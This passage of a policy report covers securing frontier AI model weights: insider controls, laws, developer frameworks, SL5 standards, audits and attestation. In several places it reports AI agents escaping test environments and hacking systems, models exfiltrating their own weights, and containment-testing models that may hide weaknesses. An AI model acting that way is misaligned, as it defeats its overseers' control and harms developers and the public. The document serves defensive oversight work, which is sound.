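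That last figure depends on the second person paying attention. If colleagues approve requests without checking them 30 per cent of the time, a single thief could succeed on the first attempt about 0.6 per cent of the time, roughly 30 times as often. Assessors can't learn much about this from a demonstration, because everyone will read the request carefully while being watched. Monitoring is more useful here, because the developer could occasionally submit a request for a dummy file with an obviously poor justification and record how many people approve it.

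The calculation also assumes that employees decide to steal independently. A state that has recruited one approver may use the same methods to recruit another, or arrange for its agent to work alongside a careless colleague. The developer can make this harder by choosing the second approver at random from a different team.

Two-person approval slows work, and engineers will want a way around it when a service fails overnight. An emergency bypass that one person can use alone would undo the protection. An assessor should look for such bypasses, and monitoring should alert someone outside the team every time one is used.

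### Insiders who run the monitoring

A security administrator may be able to switch off an alert, exclude an account from monitoring or delete a log. Even an administrator who changes nothing knows which actions set off alarms. If the administrator wants to steal the weights, adding more monitoring that they control won't help much.

The developer can give the logs to a separate team and require two people to approve changes to the monitoring rules. An assessor can check this separation by asking an administrator to delete a test log entry. An analyst who deliberately dismisses a genuine alert is harder to catch. A second reviewer could re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts and every alert about the security staff. Simulated thefts from a real employee's account would give some idea of how often analysts miss a theft.

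Managers need oversight as well. Teixeira's supervisors had better evidence than any automated record check, but they didn't pass it on. A developer should let employees report concerns directly to security staff in another part of the company, so that a manager who wants to avoid trouble can't block the report.

### Pressure on staff, and the cost of watching them

A state can threaten an employee's relatives, offer money or exploit a secret, and RAND's experts expected that the most capable states would usually succeed at an ordinary technology company. Continuous vetting may reveal debts or unexplained income, but a threatened employee may have neither and may have had a clean record until the threat. A private developer also couldn't search the government's criminal and terrorism databases without its help.

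Two-person approval protects employees from this pressure as well as protecting the weights. An engineer who can't export the weights alone is a less useful target and can truthfully say so to whoever is making the threats. The developer should also make it safe for employees to report being approached. Those who think they would lose their jobs or their right to stay in the country for reporting it have a strong reason to keep quiet, much as Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet because they feared an overreaction.

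Monitoring people by nationality would be a poor substitute. Teixeira was an American guardsman and Williams is Australian, so extra scrutiny of staff from rival countries would have missed both. Such scrutiny would also discourage the foreign researchers AI developers depend on, and make them less willing to report pressure from their home countries.

Vetting also requires an organisation to collect information a foreign intelligence service would want, such as employees' debts and travel. In 2024 GAO found that DCSA had not fully defined the privacy and security requirements for its vetting systems. DCSA has since adopted GAO's cybersecurity recommendations, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. A developer that built a similar database would need to protect it almost as carefully as the weights.

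Monitoring could also frighten employees who want to tell a regulator that their company is unsafe, because software that detects an employee sending files to a spy may also detect one sending documents to an inspector. The developer can reduce this risk if it records every access to the weights and the systems that protect them but doesn't read private messages or track whom employees talk to. This would miss some warning signs, but strict limits on copying would reduce the need to judge employees' loyalty from their private lives.

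### AI agents with staff access

Developers also give AI agents accounts that let them edit code and run jobs on internal systems. An agent has no criminal record or bank account to check, so DCSA's kind of continuous vetting is useless. Monitoring an agent's activity is easier than monitoring an employee's, because the developer can record everything the agent does without invading anyone's privacy and suspend its access without treating an employee unfairly. But an agent can finish a theft before a person reads the alert, whether it is following an intruder's instructions or exceeding the ones it was given.

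Two copies of the same model should not count as two approvers for an export of weights, because they may share the same flaw, and a message that deceives one could deceive both. A person should approve any export that an agent requests, and neither the agent nor another copy of it should be able to change that rule.

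## What do AI laws and developers promise about weight security, and who checks?

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have started to require AI developers to protect their model weights, and the largest developers had already published their own promises to do so. Most of these rules let each developer choose which attackers it will defend against, and few provide for anyone to inspect the developer's security.

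### A security standard built on CMMC

In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI systems it acquires. The order is section 1513 of the defence policy act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), and it explicitly covers model weights. The Pentagon must impose the requirements on contractors that develop, deploy, store or host the systems. The requirements must address insiders, tampering and theft, and include continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

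For the AI systems that attackers most want, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of "national security systems", the networks the government uses for intelligence, military command and classified work. Foreign intelligence services are an obvious threat to those networks, so Congress came close to saying that the protection must hold against a state. But it also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of the requirements against how much they would slow AI down, which could justify weaker ones.

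Section 1513 doesn't settle who will check contractors or how often. It requires the Pentagon to build on existing programmes as far as possible, and mentions CMMC. When the act passed, this suggested that contractors would need an outside assessment every three years. The Pentagon has since suspended CMMC's outside assessments, so the new standard could leave developers mostly assessing themselves. The Pentagon could still design a separate outside assessment for the few leading AI developers.

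The law sets no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that CMMC began with the defence act for 2020 and took nearly six years to start appearing in contracts. At a similar pace, the AI requirements would arrive in late 2031.

The Pentagon owed Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026, but it is unclear whether Congress received one. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that the Pentagon will make security a high priority. They cite a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", and think Congress may have to press hard for a serious analysis of the risks.

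Two neighbouring provisions may help. Section 1512 required a review, due by 31 August, of how the Pentagon secures its AI systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains. The section covers the right attackers, but guidance doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

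Section 1513 also covers only AI that the Pentagon acquires. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks but left out Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. Anthropic, one of the most attractive targets for a state, may therefore fall outside the framework. Any developer's newest model may also fall outside it while the company is using the model only for its own research.

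### What the 2027 defence act might add

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a bill that would impose more specific duties on companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they protect their models and who has access to the weights, and certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate. They would also have to report theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and serious vulnerabilities within seven days of determining that they are serious.

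A signed certification every 90 days is four times as frequent as CMMC's yearly affirmation, but it still relies on the company's word. The list of people with access would be more useful, because an official who saw it grow from 20 names to 200 between two certifications could ask why.

The Senate bill S. 4656, published by GovInfo, would define an incident broadly. Developers would have to report credible evidence of attempted or completed theft, and attempts by a model to copy out its own weights. The definition also includes foreign adversaries who work through insiders. A spy who carried weights out on a disk might fall outside the existing clause for defence contractors but would probably be covered by this definition.

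The proposal could become law as part of the annual defence act. The Senate committee's 2027 version, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has a section on insider-threat reporting by large AI contractors. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* presents Banks's measure as part of the defence bill. The committee also wanted prototypes of secure AI data centres and grants to help small companies pay for CMMC assessments. It finished the text a month before the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments.

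The House may prefer a weaker approach. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Jackson of Texas offered in June, would have the Pentagon advise AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting unusual behaviour, but would not require them to follow the advice. The House Armed Services Committee's separate draft, *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL*, lists a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

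An attempt to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed in July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Negotiators could still drop any of these provisions.

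A White House executive order in June rejected the idea that AI security requires licences, but by October *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's approach as licensing in practice. The administration had still not published its framework, and it was unclear which models it covered, so outsiders could not judge what it required for weights.

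### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders who might alter or transfer them.

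The law doesn't set a minimum standard for protecting model weights. It is useful because the state's attorney general can go to court to seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation if a company breaks its published promise. But a company that openly declines to defend against nation-states can comply without doing so, and promising less may even be legally safer.

Companies must review their frameworks every year and publicly explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to let one examine their security. The law protects some employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, so an engineer who knew the framework was misleading might be the state's best source of information.

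SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that knew a foreign intelligence service had copied its model and was using it for research would not have to report the theft under the law.

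New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, including most of its definitions, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office's staff could follow up on a suspicious report, although the law doesn't require regular inspections of developers' security.

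Both laws could be short-lived. Basumallik and colleagues thought Congress might use the 2027 defence act to try again to override state AI laws, after dropping an earlier attempt from the previous year's bill.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure to an "adequate" level. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it.

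Signatories to the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the signatory expects. A developer could argue that this leaves out the most capable states, but would find it hard to claim that it didn't expect them to attack.

The code is more specific about controls. Under it, developers should keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the files, restrict and monitor access, and screen staff who could reach them. The register is especially useful because an assessor could compare it with what is on the network and find copies outside the protected cluster. Developers should also run regular simulated attacks. They are expected to get an outside security review only if their own staff lack the expertise, which they are likely to judge for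 themselves.

Signatories must report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. The same deadline applies if a model copies out its own weights. They must report even if nobody has been hurt, so a European regulator could learn of a theft that the developer had no duty to report in California.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It can use these powers when it sees a reason to, but the law sets no inspection timetable.

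The Commission may soon use its enforcement powers. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both how they contain and test their models.

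Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission might also struggle to inspect the research systems that hold a developer's newest weights. Even if they are wrong, the Commission would be investigating because the companies had disclosed their own failures, and a developer can't disclose an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

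### What the developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that calls for stronger security as models become more dangerous. AI Lab Watch, a site that scrutinises these companies, examined earlier versions of all three.

Anthropic was the most explicit about which attackers it would and wouldn't resist. In its policy, the company promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The promise excluded states that specifically targeted Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and insiders who could request access to systems that process the weights. AI Lab Watch objected that the last exception might cover many employees, and that an outsider who hacked one of them would gain the same access, so the promise also excluded some fairly ordinary hackers.

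Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and to add regular risk reports. The August 2026 version still excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable states from the scope of its safeguards. Anthropic had promised in the earlier policy that a future standard, for models able to speed up AI progress dramatically, would protect weights against states.

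OpenAI didn't name the attackers it aimed to stop. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required "High" security for some models and left a stricter "Critical" standard for later. OpenAI promised to share findings from internal and independent audits within the company and publish summaries. But AI Lab Watch found the High standard so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had met it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules, Axios reported.

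Google DeepMind tied its plans to RAND's scale, recommending about SL2 for some dangerous abilities and about SL4 for models that could carry out AI research with almost no human involvement. SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading states, which made it the most ambitious of the three targets that could be compared with an outside benchmark. But Google DeepMind called these levels recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on what other companies did.

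OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones. This is partly a problem of verification. AI Lab Watch argues that strong security slows a company down and that no company can currently prove how secure it is. So each has reason to suspect that the others are cutting corners on security. A check that rivals trusted would remove one excuse for weaker security, even if the public learned very little from it.

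Limits on outgoing data are a more concrete promise. When Anthropic raised its security in May 2025, it announced early controls on how quickly data could leave the systems that held its weights. It said it hoped to make them tight enough that a thief would struggle to finish before someone noticed. It also required a second person's approval for some access to the weights. These measures could slow even the attackers Anthropic excludes. But Anthropic didn't publish the limit, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

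OpenAI now goes further and runs its most advanced training without live internet access. That doesn't by itself secure a model in public use, which has to send answers to its users. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's framework gave no details that would make its security plans credible, so outsiders can't judge whether the company has a comparable limit.

### How secure do outsiders think the laboratories are?

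Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have begun work on SL4 and others were far behind. Thiergart stressed that this was a personal assessment, since the companies don't publish their levels. Weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though Thiergart expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres.

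The security reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If this estimate and the earlier one are both roughly right, the leading companies advanced at most about one level in a year and a half, while their models became much more valuable to steal. But the two estimates come from different people using different information, and Anthropic disputes the more recent one.

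AI Lab Watch estimated that even if the companies followed their published plans, they would reach only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI. It thought SL5 would take at least a couple of years of preparation, so a developer would have to start before it had a model that needed that protection. In 2025, Thiergart's task force hoped to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years.

Estimates of this kind cannot replace an inspection, because an outside expert would be unlikely to know if a laboratory had excellent secret controls or a forgotten copy of the weights on someone's laptop.

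### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

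The containment tests are a form of continuous simulated attack. A model looking for a way out may find an open connection that an intruder could use to steal weights, and OpenAI can then close it. The tests reveal less about the risk of theft by an engineer who is allowed to move the files, or by someone who walks out with a disk. The models doing the testing may also hide a weakness they have found.

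OpenAI can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. At one gigabit per second, a thief could send out about 4.4 gigabytes in that time, less than half a per cent of a one-terabyte model. This would prevent most thefts if someone gave the order promptly and the thief was using a connection that the system controls. But it would not stop a thief from copying data in the days or months before anyone notices.

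In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues.

Improving security before training is sensible because engineers can change the systems that will hold the new weights while there are no new weights to steal. Six weeks is enough to install and test some controls, but espionage intrusions typically go undiscovered for 122 days, about three times as long. An intruder already inside could stay inactive until training began.

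Both companies made a sacrifice. But neither American nor European rules required them to get outside approval before they resumed or started training, and the public has mainly the companies' own accounts of what they fixed.

### Who checks?

| Rule | What it demands for weights | Outside check | Deadline for reporting a theft | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Security requirements that the Pentagon must write | Undecided; may follow CMMC | Undecided | Law, with no deadline for the requirements |
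| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Disclosure of security measures and of who has access | Pentagon receives a certification every 90 days | 72 hours | Proposed |
| SB 53 | Publish a security plan and follow it | No regular inspection; attorney general can sue | 15 days, if someone dies or is injured | In force |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | New state office; no regular inspection | 72 hours, under similar definitions | From January 2027 |
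| EU AI Act and code | Adequate protection, with specific controls for signatories | Commission can investigate when it chooses | 5 days for signatories | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |

Most periodic checks are internal, such as the yearly framework review that SB 53 requires. Outside assessors visit some developers every year for FedRAMP, but they may never see the systems that store the weights.

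Developers run the continuous checks themselves. OpenAI's models test its containment and Anthropic limits its outgoing data, and either could be more valuable than a visit every three years. But no law requires an outsider to routinely confirm that Anthropic's limit is low enough to matter or that OpenAI's training systems are cut off from the internet. Nor does any law require routine outside checks of the access lists or the search for intruders. The Commission can ask for such evidence if it investigates, unless the research exemption prevents it.

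## What evidence would show that weights are safe from a state attacker?

A regulator that could inspect an AI developer at any time would still have to decide what to look for. Three proposals published in early 2026 help with this. The SL5 task force drafted a list of protections, a group of AI policy researchers described how deeply auditors should look, and a European standards body explained how to keep the results up to date.

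### Protections against the most capable states

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first draft of the SL5 standard, dated March 2026, with RAND's top category of attacker, OC5, in mind. They imagined a developer close to automating its own AI research. Such a developer might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which would make it easier to cut the model off from the internet.

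The SL5 draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue of controls that FedRAMP's Rev5 path also uses. NIST leaves blanks in many controls for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills them in for a particular purpose. For example, NIST doesn't fix how often an organisation should rescreen its staff, but the draft sets the interval at 18 months for ordinary staff and 13 months for those closest to the weights. A company that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what it would have to add. NIST is preparing its own AI overlays, but in a January outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumed only that organisations already had its "moderate" set of controls.

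The SL5 draft covers 43 controls. Under it, the developer would keep its most valuable models on a network with no outside connections. Any machine there that handles the weights directly would belong to a "weight enclave", which runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers could try new code elsewhere on the network, but not inside an enclave. Each enclave must fit in one building, and any transfer too large for its narrow outgoing link must travel on encrypted disks. These limits could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres.

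The buildings would follow the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle their most sensitive secrets. They would have continuous walls, double doors that never open together, and shielding to keep outsiders from picking up the faint radio signals computers give off. Only staff vetted to the highest of five levels could enter unescorted, and always in pairs.

The AI chips would have to prevent even their host servers from reading the weights. They would store their own keys, encrypt the data they exchange and run only signed software. Developers would inspect equipment for tampering and protect links between buildings with encryption devices from two manufacturers, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the data. They would also screen training data for hidden attacks, although Thiergart and colleagues concede that current methods don't work well enough against sophisticated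 attackers.

The first draft concentrates on protections that take years to prepare. Engineers must put a chip's security features into its design before manufacturing begins, so a developer that waits until it needs them will be too late. Secure buildings and a pool of thoroughly vetted staff also take time. The task force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on current trends, AI will probably start to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

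Some of these protections, such as the shielding, the wiring of the outgoing link and the design of the chips, change so rarely that an assessor could check them once and return only after building work or a delivery of new equipment. Ideally, the assessor would start during construction, while the inside of the walls is still visible.

Other protections can fail in a moment. Someone might sign the wrong program or let a stranger in, so the developer needs continuous records of what software ran, how much data left and who entered. The draft also calls for continuous checks that the chips are running approved software, with logs that would reveal tampering.

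The draft requires simulated thefts, in which testers try to get data out, to test whether the protections would stop an attacker. It lets the developer decide how often to run them. Developers must also test a sample of chips before accepting them, for example by trying to read protected memory from the server or to load unsigned software.

The draft lets a developer's own security chief approve its secure buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. A regulator would have good reason to doubt that it does, because self-assessment proved unreliable among defence contractors.

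### How much could an auditor rule out?

Independent auditors could check such protections, but their conclusions would depend on how much the company let them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. The audits would cover several risks, including model theft. A level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's security was very poor.

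| Level | Auditors' time and access | What they could still miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, some documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records and interviews across the company | Problems in anything they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
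| AAL-3 | Several years; authority to examine anything, with extensive monitoring | Compromised monitoring systems or hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and hardware tests | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for leading AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

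The levels are designed mainly to address the risk that a company will deceive its auditors. When a state steals weights, however, an honest company may hand over records that an intruder has altered. AAL-3 auditors assume that the monitoring works as intended, but a capable intruder would try to disrupt it. A regulator worried about the most capable states would therefore want something close to AAL-4, the level furthest from being ready.

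One obstacle is that auditors would have to know they had seen everything relevant. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which takes little effort and is hard to detect. They suggest paying employees who reveal omissions, and accounting for all of a company's computing power so that a large secret project would show up as a gap. Such accounting would help against a dishonest company but do little against a thief, since copying a model takes far less computing power than training one.

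Auditors also need sensitive information, and the details that prove a system secure may help someone break into it. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, could eventually solve part of this problem, but they are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use. In early trials with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, secure hardware let evaluators test a model while each side kept its information private. These trials used only small models that were not in commercial use.

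Finally, an AAL-3 or AAL-4 conclusion has to stay true after the auditors reach it, even though somebody can switch off a protection in seconds. Placing auditors permanently inside the company, as US regulators do with their own staff at nuclear plants and the largest banks, is one solution that needs no new technology. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the several million dollars a year this would take is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

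### Conclusions that lapse

Brundage and colleagues would base how often they check something on how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine a company's management and overall security in depth once or twice a year. They would also do reviews after events such as a training run, a release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover settings and other things that change from day to day.

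Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, and would lapse or lose its rating if one of them failed. For example, an auditor might conclude that a thief would need at least 500 days to copy a model through the developer's only outgoing link. If the developer installed a second link, the conclusion would lapse that day, whereas a three-year certificate might remain valid until the next assessment. A condition can also fail without any change by the developer, for instance if researchers find a better way to compress models.

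It is hard to decide which changes should suspend the certificate. If every software update did, people would ignore suspensions. But if the threshold were too high, a developer might be able to move the weights to a new cluster without a review. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not yet agreed on a threshold.

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) describes how automated monitoring could support a certificate. ETSI, a European standards organisation, wrote it for AI systems in general, and its examples include a support assistant that might leak personal data. The provider turns each requirement into a measurement with a threshold, and the people who will rely on the results approve this plan. Software then collects the evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's status. The cycle can repeat on a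 schedule, after an update or in response to a security anomaly, and later cycles check whether repairs have worked.

In the most automated version, the certification body's computers read the evidence directly and can renew or revoke a "living certificate". ETSI makes the provider liable for the integrity of the evidence. That liability gives the provider a strong reason to be honest, but it wouldn't help if a state had altered the evidence without the provider's knowledge.

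Even this system needs an initial assessment, as Shea Brown argues in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* (2026). Somebody has to approve ETSI's monitoring plan before the monitoring starts, and again after any significant change. Brown, who founded an AI audit firm, regards that approval as a point-in-time assessment. The monitoring software itself might not work, and an untested program used to check it might not work either.

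Brown's firm sells such assessments, but the argument is sound. A script can confirm every day that no more than 200 megabytes left an enclave, but not that 200 megabytes is a safe limit or that the enclave has no other exit. Brown thinks the initial assessment of a monitoring system could take only weeks. An assessment for model weights would probably take longer, because the assessors would also have to examine buildings and chips.

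### A worked example

Suppose a developer keeps just one model, one terabyte in size, in a single enclave and uses it only for internal research. The hardware on the outgoing link can carry at most 200 megabytes a day, which is enough for more than 30 million words of plain text. The table lists eight protections and the evidence a regulator could ask for. The 13-month interval between staff checks comes from the SL5 draft, and the other intervals are illustrative.

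| Protection | Evidence and frequency | Who gathers it | Which claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of every copy | Daily automated search for files that match the weights; surprise search of the premises twice a year | Developer runs the daily search; outside assessor visits | Controls are in place |
| Keys held in hardware | Attempts to extract a key from each new type of chip; signed report whenever a chip starts | Specialist laboratory attacks the chips; outside body checks the reports | Attempts: controls would stop the attacker. Reports: controls are in place |
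| Narrow outgoing link | Inspection of the cables and a speed test after any building work; constant metering | Outside assessor, who also controls the meter | Controls are in place and would slow the attacker; no full copy has left by this route |
| Approved software only | Constant log of programs; monthly attempt to run an unapproved one | Developer keeps the log; outside testers make the attempt | Log: controls are in place. Attempt: controls would stop the attacker |
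| Two-person access | Record of every approval; about once a month, a dummy request that staff should refuse | Developer keeps the record; outside testers send the request | Record: controls are in place. Request: controls would stop a lone insider |
| Staff vetting | Background check before access and every 13 months; constant monitoring of work on the enclave | Developer, with government help if available | Controls are in place; weak evidence that no insider works for a state |
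| Supplier checks | X-rays and electrical tests on a random sample from every delivery | Specialist laboratory | Controls are in place; weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the equipment |
| Search for intruders | Constant monitoring; deep search twice a year, with simulated intruders to measure how many the searchers find | Developer, then an outside team with government intelligence | Nobody has got in |

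The outgoing link's low capacity provides unusually strong evidence. Copying the whole model through it would take 5,000 days, or 500 if the thief compressed the files to a tenth of their size. In a year the link could carry only 73 gigabytes of the 100-gigabyte compressed copy. An assessor who trusted the link's hardware could therefore conclude that no complete copy had left through it that year, even if an intruder had been inside the whole time.

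That may matter more to a regulator than showing that nobody has got in. But it depends on other rows in the table, because the link's meter would show nothing unusual if the register missed a copy on another network or two employees carried out a disk.

The developer might find the limit too restrictive if thousands of AI agents were using the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave before they leave, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. If the developer raised the limit to two gigabytes a day, the compressed copy would take only 50 days to smuggle out. The regulator would then have to rely much more on the search for intruders.

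### Can a machine prove that it is healthy?

An intruder who controls a server can make it report that everything is normal. Hardware attestation is meant to solve this by having the chip produce evidence that the server can't forge.

The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. As the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the fingerprints with its secret key and sends them to a separate computer, the verifier. The verifier checks the signature and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the fingerprints match those of approved software. If an intruder replaced the software, the fingerprints would not match and the weights would stay encrypted.

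A correct report shows which software the chip loaded, but the approved software may have a flaw that an intruder exploits later. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an intruder could leak the weights by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. Chips could prevent this by enforcing a fixed sequence of operations, or by running only large blocks of operations that engineers have checked in advance. It is still unclear whether either method would be practical for everyday training and research.

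Attackers may also try to extract the chip's key, which would let them sign a false report. Makers of commercial AI chips do not try to resist physical attacks, according to Thiergart and colleagues. They also note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. An attacker who compromised that processor might not have to break the AI chip's own defences.

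A state that tampered with a chip during manufacturing might bypass every protection on it, including attestation. Inspectors can look for such tampering, but only in a sample of chips, because some tests destroy the chip. Suppose they choose 300 chips at random from a delivery of 10,000 and always recognise an altered one. If a state has altered 100 chips, the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it has altered only five, the chance is about 14 per cent. A careful attacker would alter as few as possible, although it would then need some way to get those chips into the right servers.

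Attestation also doesn't cover machines that don't take part, such as a forgotten server with an old copy of the weights. It wouldn't detect an engineer misusing an approved export tool either, because that doesn't change any fingerprints. A regulator should therefore treat attestation as good evidence that particular chips started with the right software, and look for other evidence that nobody has taken the weights.

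### The checks are targets too

A spy could learn a great deal from the evidence in the table. Monitoring records show who can reach the weights and which alarms the analysts tend to dismiss, and an assessor's report may list weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed. The hackers who broke into F5 took information about unfixed weaknesses in its products.

Assessors can also give an attacker a way in. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven risks that arise when outsiders evaluate AI models, based on discussions with 39 experts. These include theft of the model, theft of an evaluator's login, and access that remains open after the evaluator has finished. The risks are real, though Google supported the project and AI companies have an interest in limiting what outsiders can see. Hurel and colleagues recommend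 giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time.

Some evaluators who study how a model behaves need to examine its weights, but people who assess the security of the weights rarely do. They can try exporting a dummy file, measure the speed of a link and inspect a door without touching the model. A regulator could therefore deny them access to the weights and lose very little evidence.

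For other sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises, use monitored devices and divide the information so that few of them see everything. But a lead auditor has to combine the findings to judge whether an attacker could get from one weakness to the next, and a state would have reason to recruit that person. The developer and the regulator would need to vet and protect the lead auditor as carefully as the staff who handle the weights.

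Continuous monitoring creates a further problem because the monitoring data has to leave the enclave. Brundage and colleagues suggest using data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so that an auditor could receive readings from a data centre without anyone being able to send commands back in. But a diode would not stop a thief from hiding pieces of the model in the outgoing readings, so the readings have to count towards the outgoing limit. In the worked example, a million 500-byte log entries would total 500 megabytes a day, more than twice what the link can carry.

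The developer could instead keep the logs inside and send out a 32-byte fingerprint of each hour's entries, which would total less than a kilobyte a day. On the next visit, the assessor could recalculate the fingerprints from the stored logs to see whether anyone had changed an entry since. This would protect old logs against an intruder who arrived later or wanted to erase their tracks, but it would not expose false entries written before the system calculated the fingerprint.

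### Who has the skills and the secrets?

A team assessing an SL5 data centre would need to understand chip design, radio shielding, AI training and the methods of intelligence services. Few firms are likely to employ people with all of these skills. Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. They point out that there is an established security testing industry to draw on. But many AI experts own shares in the companies they would assess, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares and require everyone else to disclose theirs.

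Ordinary companies already struggle to find people who can assess AI. According to Brown, Australia's financial regulator found in 2026 that many internal audit and risk teams at large banks, insurers and pension funds lacked the necessary skills and tools. Brown argues that an organisation that can't assess an AI system once can't design reliable monitoring for it either. So a regulator that chose continuous monitoring for lack of assessors would face the same shortage.

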